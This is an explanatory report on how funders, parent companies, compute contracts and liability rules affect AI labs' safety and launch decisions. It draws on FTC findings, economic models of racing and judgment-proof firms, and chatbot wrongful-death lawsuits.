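# How investors and parent companies affect safety decisions about language-model products

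## Who funds language-model products, and what can funders decide?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies sell them as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and as a service, billed by use, that other firms build into their own software. The models are expensive to make. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that training a model of that generation cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, repeats his estimate.

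Sales did not cover sums like these, at least at first. In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a venture-capital event that his company had never made any revenue and had no plan to. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, recounts this in a history for the AI Now Institute. He argues that AI companies later built their business models hastily, partly to pay for computing and partly to satisfy investors.

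In this report, a funder is a parent company, private investor or public shareholder whose capital pays for a product. A safety decision is a company's choice about testing, safeguards, launch, delay, restriction or withdrawal, made to reduce harm from a model. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Funders can still influence the people who apply these rules.

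Funders' interests can differ from everyone else's for two reasons. The first is externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, the developer keeps the subscription fee even though the victim loses money. The second is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's further debts. An investor who puts in $1 billion may gain many times that if the product succeeds, but can lose at most $1 billion if it does enormous damage.

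### Four funding arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a unit inside a parent company. Google bought the lab DeepMind in 2014 for $500 million, by Merchant's account, and Google's parent Alphabet owns it outright. Meta has its own AI division, and xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded, belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. A parent can set the unit's budget, appoint its head, and order or stop a launch without a special contract.

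OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, but they have strategic investors, which also do business with the lab, usually by selling it computing power or reselling its models. This business can matter more to the investor than its shares. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) put Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion for July to September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft's net gain on its investment in OpenAI was $207 million for the same quarter.

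Labs also raise money from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies in the hope of selling them at a higher price, and from sovereign funds, which invest a state's money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists reported investments in Anthropic of $4.5 billion from Singapore's GIC, $4.75 billion from Coatue and $3 billion from Sequoia. These investors generally don't sell anything to the lab, so their return depends on the price they get for their shares.

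Companies can also have public shareholders, who buy shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The Tech Portal reported that the IPO raised $81.3 billion at a price that valued the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, so the new buyers got roughly 7% of the shares.

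One company can have several of these arrangements at once, as Anthropic does in the table. The information on its strategic investors' stakes comes from its amended prospectus, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The information on its cloud contracts comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi.

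| Arrangement | Company | Owner or funder | Stake, autumn 2026 | Main commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a parent | Google DeepMind | Alphabet | All | Gemini models run in Google's search and cloud products |
| Unit inside a parent | Meta's AI division | Meta | All | Models for Meta's own apps |
| Unit inside a parent | xAI | SpaceX | All | Shared data centres, which SpaceX also rents to Anthropic |
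| Strategic investor | OpenAI | Microsoft | About 24% | Revenue share until 2030; $250 billion of extra cloud purchases (Infobae) |
| Strategic investor | Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7%, without votes | $110 billion of cloud purchases; resale of Claude (thezvi) |
| Strategic investor | Anthropic | Google | 13.7%, without votes | $111 billion of cloud purchases; resale of Claude (thezvi) |
| Venture and sovereign funds | Anthropic | GIC, Coatue, Sequoia and others | Each under 5% | Usually none |
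| Public shareholders | Anthropic | Buyers in the November IPO | About 7% | None |

Ownership percentages change. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in late 2025, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). Amazon's percentage understates its interest in Anthropic because it also holds notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. It would own 23.8% if it converted them all, but an ownership cap prevents this, and Amazon declined to waive it.

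### How funders exert influence

Shareholders normally influence a company by electing its directors, who appoint the chief executive. At the largest AI developers, this influence is often limited. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares at Meta, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such shares as a founder's protection against shareholder pressure. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of its votes through a special share, while Amazon and Google have no votes.

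A funder can also gain access to a company's board without holding many votes. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, which let it follow the discussion but not vote. FTC staff noted that one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. After Microsoft gave up the observer's seat, a spokesperson said it would keep receiving information from OpenAI through regular stakeholder meetings on subjects including safety and security.

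Directors have some legal room to refuse investors' demands. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and suggests that some investors might value the shares lower because of it.

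Contracts can give a funder rights beyond those attached to its shares. The best evidence is the FTC staff report, which draws on internal documents the agency used its legal powers to demand about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and one gave it input on a subject redacted in the published version. FTC staff considered these rights a potential means of influence and said the partners had used them to varying degrees.

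A more mundane clause, on model parity, may matter more to safety. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own service, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. In an internal note on this kind of parity, a cloud company described simultaneous availability as its "core ask". Under such a clause, a lab that wanted to try a model on its own customers for a month, where it could watch for misuse, before any reseller got it would probably need the partner's agreement. The FTC staff did not draw this conclusion because they were writing about competition, and nothing they published shows a partner using parity to block a cautious release.

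The report is a staff study and makes no finding of illegality. The companies' documents run only to September 2024, and the report often attributes a term to "at least one partnership" without identifying which. OpenAI and Microsoft have since renegotiated, and OpenAI may now use other cloud providers. The report therefore establishes that funders obtained terms of this kind, but not which of them remain in force.

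A funder, or even a rival, can also gain leverage over a lab by supplying its computing capacity. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI and also rents it data-centre capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that the contract is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic later expanded these arrangements to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Losing a supplier of that size at three months' notice would hurt a lab, and its managers know this even if the supplier never mentions it.

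Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google for sales. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company warned prospective investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

Investors can also pay in instalments. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion as the lab meets milestones. The lab's incentives depend on what those milestones are. A revenue target rewards an early launch, but a funder could also set a target that rewards passing a safety test.

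Share-based pay gives people inside a company a financial stake in its safety decisions. At the offering price, the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders were worth nearly $150 billion in total, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, while most of the remainder stays locked up for as long as 180 days. If an engineer advises against a release during those months, her advice could affect the value of her own shares. She may give the same advice anyway, but the incentive exists even if no investor pressures her.

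Finally, a funder can decline to invest in the next round. This threat is strongest when the funder can do without the lab. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." The FTC report also describes a cloud company that reasoned internally that if its partner could not raise more money, it could resell the partner's machines or use them itself. The threat looks weak for Anthropic in late 2026. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have gone without a new round for some time.

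### Compute contracts as fixed costs

Even with that much cash, a lab may not be free to wait, because it also has compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the lab uses it. thezvi quotes the phrase "regardless of actual usage" for Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $252 billion. The Tech Portal put all purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

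Some of this money returns to the cloud companies that invested it, because the labs promise to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff called this circular spending and saw it as a way for the investor to limit its possible loss. One cloud company had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately, but the internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one ranked the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

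Delaying a launch out of caution costs a lab more if it has already committed to paying for computing. For example, a lab might spend 60 cents on computing for every dollar of sales (an invented figure). If it pays only for what it uses, a delay that loses $1 billion in sales also saves $600 million, so the delay costs $400 million. If it has already promised to pay for the machines, the delay costs the full $1 billion, unless it can use them for other work, such as training its next model.

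Once the contract is signed, a bill that a company must pay either way does not affect its choice between two launch dates, except through the lost saving just described, provided the company is sure to survive both. The bill can affect the choice if survival is in doubt. Anthropic charges mostly by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

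Anthropic would need substantial revenue growth to meet these contracts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. That is slightly less than the $69.8 billion due under the contracts in the next twelve months, and the company also has to pay salaries. Spread evenly over ten years, the remaining $826 billion would come to more than $80 billion a year, though the real schedule is uneven and some contracts run longer. The company's cash would cover the shortfall from a bad year or so, but not from a decade of flat sales.

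A run rate is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. The Hindustan Times gave Anthropic's run rate as $65 billion at the end of July 2026, against actual revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. The gap reflects fast growth. Run rates should be read with care because they include sales not yet made, whereas the compute contracts are already binding.

A lab under these contracts therefore needs to grow even if all its investors are patient. Executives who signed them have left themselves less room to delay later. An outsider looking for an investor's instruction to hurry may not find one, because investors didn't need to give it.

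### Seeing influence from outside

Most of what passes between a funder and a lab is never made public. Private companies don't have to publish their shareholder agreements, and informal conversations go unrecorded. Even simple facts can stay hidden for years. The size of Google's stake in Anthropic was secret until 2025, when court filings showed that Google owned 14%, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, Data Center Dynamics reported.

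Court records are useful because a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over papers it would never publish. Regulators can also compel documents, but they then redact them, and the redactions in the FTC report often hide what a partner controlled. A company that plans an IPO must file a registration document (an S-1 in the United States) that describes its ownership, main contracts and risks. Anthropic's S-1 names only two large outside shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet. It does not name funds that held less than 5% and were not selling shares in the offering.

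Sometimes the other party to an AI company's deal publishes the more informative document. SpaceX's prospectus contained the ninety-day clause, and Microsoft's quarterly report gives the size of its business with OpenAI. But the other party's filings can also omit a deal. For example, capefearadvisors found a computing deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, in a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the securities regulator.

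Papers of this kind establish that a funder could press for a launch or a delay, but showing that it did so takes more direct evidence, such as an email, board minutes or testimony from someone who was present for the decision.

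## When does cutting safety work pay a funder?

Suppose a company has a model ready to sell and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. Whether the company's funder should want to grant them depends on five quantities:

- G is what the funder gains if the model launches now instead of in three months.
- H is the cost, in dollars, of a serious harm the model might do.
- d is how much the extra testing lowers the probability of that harm.
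- A is the most the funder can lose.
- q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the company and makes it pay.

Waiting benefits society if d × H exceeds G. The funder instead compares G with q × d × min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. This amount is lower than d × H because the company may escape paying and because limited liability caps the funder's loss at A.

In an invented example, launching now instead of waiting for extra testing gains $2 billion. The testing would make a $500 billion harm one percentage point less likely (d = 0.01), and the company has an even chance of having to pay for that harm (q = 0.5). Waiting therefore spares society an expected $5 billion (0.01 × $500 billion) at a cost of $2 billion. The same calculation gives different results for different funders.

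| Who decides | Most they can lose | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Better choice for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | The full $500 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| A start-up's shareholders | $100 billion | 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion | Launch |
| A parent company liable for everything | $3,000 billion | 0.5 × 0.01 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion | Wait |
| A parent company whose subsidiary alone is liable | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Launch |

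The parent has the same model and faces the same risk in the last two rows. It switches from waiting to launching only because a legally separate subsidiary sells the product.

The start-up would launch even if it were certain to have to pay (q = 1), since 1% of $100 billion is only $1 billion. With q at 0.5, its shareholders would need more than $400 billion at stake for waiting to be worthwhile. Even the fully liable parent would launch if the chance of having to pay fell below 40%. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its IPO price, so its shareholders would wait in this example. Victims could collect only a much smaller amount, because most of that value is profit that investors expect in future years, but the shareholders would still lose it.

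The cap on losses distorts decisions about rare, enormous harms much more than decisions about common ones. Suppose the testing instead cuts the probability of a $10 billion harm by 50 percentage points. Society's expected saving is again $5 billion. But the start-up can now pay for all of the damage, so it waits, because waiting saves it an expected $2.5 billion (0.5 × 0.5 × $10 billion).

### What the calculation assumes

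The calculation for society counts the funder's gain as society's gain. If the company earns its $2 billion by taking customers from a rival with an equally good product, society gets almost nothing from the early launch, which makes waiting look even better. If customers would get far more value from the product than they pay for it, society loses more than $2 billion by waiting. Calculating H also requires putting a dollar value on everything, including deaths.

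Using a single number for d assumes we know how much the testing helps, but for rare harms nobody knows this with any precision. It also assumes that the harm wouldn't happen anyway. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's caution may barely change the probability of harm, and waiting may not be worth $2 billion even to society.

The funder in the example cares only about average outcomes. A real executive who would lose her career over a disaster may be more careful. Shareholders of a lab close to default may be less careful, because they have almost nothing left to lose and a successful launch might save their investment.

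The size of an investor's stake doesn't affect whether cutting safety work pays, because someone who owns 14% of a lab gets 14% of the gain and bears 14% of the loss. Strategic investors that sell computing power also gain sales from an early launch, and they could reuse the machines if the lab collapsed. They therefore have more reason to favor launching, unless the lab's failure would damage their own products too.

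### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 in losses to others the same as one that causes $30,000, because he loses everything either way. His larger example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in losses. The company may build a plant that it shouldn't, and if it does build one, it may spend too little on making it safe.

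In his model, an injurer chooses an amount of care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose the injurer cares only about average outcomes, has A to lose and must pay for every accident he causes. He then minimises x + p(x) × A instead. If A is low enough, he takes no care at all. Above that level, he takes more care as A rises.

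This result holds under strict liability, where the injurer pays whenever he causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose that launching now carries a 5% risk of the $500 billion harm, that waiting carries a 4% risk, and that a court would accept waiting as sufficient care. Under strict liability, waiting saves the start-up the same $0.5 billion as before. Under negligence, it saves the start-up its entire expected payment, 0.5 × 0.05 × $100 billion, or $2.5 billion, so it waits. For this to work, the company must be able to predict how much testing a court would consider enough.

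Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the ranking of the two rules can reverse when care costs money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a related effect, credited to the economist Beard, in which limited assets can subsidize safety spending. If an accident would bankrupt the company, any money it had saved by spending less on safety would go to the victims anyway. This subsidy is tiny for rare harms. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy, a dollar spent on safety still costs the shareholders 99 cents.

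A company can also avoid paying because nobody catches it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, pointed out that economists had conflated this problem with insolvency, and proposed separating the two. In the launch decision, the chance of getting caught is part of q, and a larger A does not raise it. Suppose a model would help swindlers write letters that cost their victims $20 billion, and testing would make this 40 percentage points less likely. Waiting for the tests would save society $8 billion on average. But few victims could show which model wrote the letter they received. If q were 0.05, waiting would save even the richest parent only $0.4 billion on average, and it would launch.

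Contracts can lower q as well. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service. Many are also young and have little money, so A is low too. But a clause in a user's contract would not normally bind a stranger whom the product harms.

One remedy Shavell considered is for a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding a shareholder, such as a parent company, responsible for harm done by the company it owns. He argued that this reduces risk to the extent that the shareholder has assets at stake and can control what the company does. A parent that sets its AI unit's budget and approves its launches meets both conditions. The threat of such a ruling could lead the parent in the example to wait after all, if it thought the ruling likely enough.

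### Racing against rivals

G, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on what rivals do. If a three-month delay means losing customers for good, G is large. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's safety precautions matter.

Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

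If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also accepts more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More rivals therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

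Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

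Funders can affect the enmity term, which measures how much a lab loses if a rival wins. Google owns one lab outright and a large minority stake in Anthropic, so it loses less than a sole owner would if Anthropic beats its own lab. The model implies that overlapping ownership like this makes a race safer. But the model assumes a single prize, whereas several real labs sell similar products at the same time, and one that launches a month late still finds customers.

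*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a softer contest, in which arriving earlier increases a lab's share of a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab considers only its own loss. The model follows three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets the pace for all of them, it takes 69 months and the probability is 4.1%.

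Most of that difference comes from the contest. The contest accounts for over 90% of it if Gan removes the contest before the uncounted losses, and 65% if he averages over both orders. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the two figures are 69% and 44%. These percentages depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would pick the speed he had assumed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it gives no evidence that labs are racing at that speed.

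In Gan's model, a single cautious lab achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 lab employees had signed a petition for an international system to slow development. The petition acknowledged that no lab could risk stopping alone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would leave the race as fast as before. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may also deter labs from agreeing on a pace among themselves, even where the law would allow it.

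Rivals don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research without any law or contract because going faster would endanger their own future profits. In between, either outcome is possible. Patience makes restraint more likely, so a funder who values profits ten years away has more reason to slow down than one who hopes to sell next year.

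Restraint pays only when the risk of disaster is very high. In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, two equally advanced firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if the disaster risk from racing is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If safety research moves at half of top speed and racing would make profits grow by 20% a year, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster every year. Below that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing. The firms also have no reason to slow down to prevent harm that falls on outsiders and leaves both firms in business.

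In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can't react. Labs decide repeatedly and watch each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether labs should disclose what they have built.

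### A model provider and its business customers

The race models deal with disasters, but most language-model failures are smaller, and the company that suffers is often a customer of the developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much safety profit-seeking companies would supply in that situation. Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give their customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

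The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, and each firm can add safety training of its own. Finally, the firms compete for consumers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Only the firms lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the model isn't valuable enough to let one firm drive out the others.

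The provider invests in safety even though accidents cost it nothing, because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the value that its training creates. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit. This result assumes that bargaining power is equal, that the provider charges subscription fees, that general training carries over moderately well to each firm's own task (ρ = 0.5), and that the firms would still do some training themselves. Together, the firms would pay for more safety training, but each negotiates alone. The provider's investors would therefore see a return on only part of the safety that its customers want.

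The firms have the opposite bias. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, and it counts that business as a gain although the industry gains nothing from it. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), a cut in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. So competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a level. Adding competitors may not make products safer, though, because it also lowers profits, which reduces what each firm is willing to spend. But one round of training by the provider serves every firm, so the provider does more of it when it has more customers.

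Tsoy also worked through several kinds of regulation, assuming perfect enforcement:

- A minimum safety standard for the firms' products changes nothing if the market already meets it. A stricter standard makes the firms train up to it, and the provider trains at least as much as before.
- A minimum standard for the provider's model makes the provider train more, but the firms cut their own training in response. The final product gets safer only if the provider's training alone exceeds what the product would otherwise have had. A lower minimum can still raise the industry's profit by shifting work to the company whose training helps everyone.
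- Larger fines for accidents raise safety spending and reduce profits.
- Subsidies raise both, but somebody has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that a tax on the same companies could cover part of a subsidy to the provider.

If standards or audits are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. If a regulator only shifts existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the new costs and safety stays the same. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and safety spending can even fall.

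### The case that safety pays

The main argument against the pessimistic calculation is already in Tsoy's model: business customers pay for reliability. If a bank's chatbot misquotes interest rates, the bank loses money and looks for another supplier. Safety work that prevents such mistakes is part of product quality. In the launch example, suppose that three more months of testing make the model reliable enough to earn an extra $1.6 billion. Waiting then costs only $0.4 billion, which is less than the $0.5 billion in legal losses the start-up avoids, so it waits.

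*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three commercial reasons for labs to do safety research: it protects their reputation with customers and recruits, helps them comply with regulation, and can make their models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. The study found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and 39% of them were about improving human feedback.

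They found no papers in scope on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and only one that built deliberately misaligned models to test safety techniques on. They expected companies to have little incentive to study either subject, or to design systems that are safe by construction. This fits the view that companies do the safety research that pays. The evidence is fairly weak, because labs keep some research unpublished. All three labs were also founded partly out of concern about AI risk, so some of the research would probably have happened without a commercial reason.

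A second argument is that an incident reduces brand value even without a lawsuit. Customers can leave within weeks, without waiting years for a court to decide who was at fault. If testing makes an embarrassing failure 20 percentage points less likely, and the failure would drive away $15 billion in business, waiting saves the company $3 billion on average, which is more than the $2 billion it gives up. The actual loss depends on how strongly customers and markets react, which has to be measured. It may be smaller if the incident also frightens people away from the company's rivals.

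*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough safety documentation serves commercial interests as well as public ones, partly because responsible developers would face less liability under the legal framework it proposes. Documentation helps most when a company acted on what it recorded, and it would hurt a company that launched despite its own engineers' written objections.

Some shareholders own a bit of everything, such as a pension fund that holds the same small percentage of every listed company. If half of the $500 billion harm would fall on other companies in the fund's portfolio, waiting saves those companies an expected $2.5 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the AI company loses by waiting. The fund should therefore want the AI company to wait even if q is zero. The fund also gains nothing when one of its companies takes customers from another, so it has much less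 reason to want a race.

There are good replies to this argument. Much of the harm from AI could fall on people instead of listed companies, and a stolen election or most deaths wouldn't show up in a portfolio's returns. Many of these shareholders also have little say at companies where founders control the votes. The portfolio also depends on AI. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. A fund that owns chipmakers and cloud companies also loses money on those if development slows. If a delay cost those companies $1 billion on top of the AI company's $2 billion, the fund in the example would prefer the launch to go ahead.

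### Which quantities decide

In both cases, waiting pays a funder if R + d × L exceeds G, where R is the extra revenue that a safer product earns. L is what the funder would expect to lose if the harm happened, including damages, lost customers and falls in the value of its other holdings.

R depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are paying customers who can tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, R can be large and commercial pressure favours safety. But nobody pays extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger commit fraud, except perhaps to avoid embarrassment. R is close to zero for that kind of harm, and the funder's decision depends on whether anyone can trace the damage.

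For rare catastrophes, the limit on shareholders' losses matters most. The start-up's shareholders can't lose more than $100 billion on their shares, whether through court judgments or lost customers, so a one-percentage-point fall in the risk is worth at most $1 billion to them. They would wait only if R exceeded $1 billion or they had enough at stake in other companies. Wealthier labs and parent companies have more to lose, so this problem should shrink for any given size of harm as AI companies grow, but it would remain for harms larger than the companies' value.

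Competition can raise or lower safety spending. In Tsoy's model it raises spending above what the firms would jointly choose, because a safer firm wins customers. In the race models it lowers safety, because the prize goes to whoever arrives first. According to Felstead, there may be some profit motive to develop safe AI, but fierce competition may distort its costs and benefits. Much therefore depends on how long an early lead lasts. G is large if early customers stay for years, but small if they can switch models easily, because a lab that launches three months late with a better product can then win them back.

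The reduction in risk from testing, d, is the hardest quantity for outsiders to check. In the example, the fully liable parent waits if testing lowers the risk by one percentage point and launches if it lowers the risk by less than 0.8 points. No existing test could distinguish those two figures for a disaster that has never happened. Executives who want to launch can sincerely believe the lower figure, and a funder who cuts the testing budget also cuts the work most likely to show that they are wrong.

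## How much legal cost reaches investors and parent companies?

When a company weighs a product launch, harm to outsiders costs its funders very little unless someone makes the company pay for it. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over suicides and a killing, and a few have also sued the companies' funders.

A family that blames a chatbot for a death usually sues the company that sells it, claiming that the design was defective or the company was careless. The family may also sue the executives who made the decisions and the firms that supplied the technology, but shareholders are the hardest to hold liable.

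### Why shareholders rarely pay

Limited liability protects investors even if the company can't pay its victims in full, unless a court pierces the corporate veil and holds shareholders liable. Shavell thought veil-piercing would reduce risk where a shareholder has assets and can control what the company does, but Florida law requires more. In an order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) said the claimant must show that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, that the shareholder used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Owning and controlling the stock is not enough. So a parent that sets its subsidiary's budget and approves its launches would probably keep its protection in Florida, unless it had also misused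 the corporate form. Other states have their own versions of the test.

Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, but not from claims over their own acts. A funder that helps design a product or supplies part of it can face the same claims as any other designer or supplier. Strategic investors are more exposed to these claims than venture funds because they sell computing power or technology to the lab.

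The protection also makes little difference if the subsidiary can afford to pay. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot, and his father has filed a wrongful-death suit. If Google had to pay damages, its parent, Alphabet, would not necessarily owe anything. But Alphabet owns all of Google, so Alphabet's shareholders would still bear the full cost.

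### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. It had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. The complaint in the Garcia case alleges that they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left Google in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies.

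In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with computing power and received a note that could convert into shares. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google also rehired both founders, took on several key employees and gave up the note.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Alphabet. She alleged that the app was defective, partly because its chatbots behaved so much like real people. She also alleged that the founders had set up the company to avoid Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that they left behind a "shell of a company"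 when they returned to Google. If that were true, Google would have found a way to profit from a product it thought too risky to launch under its own name.

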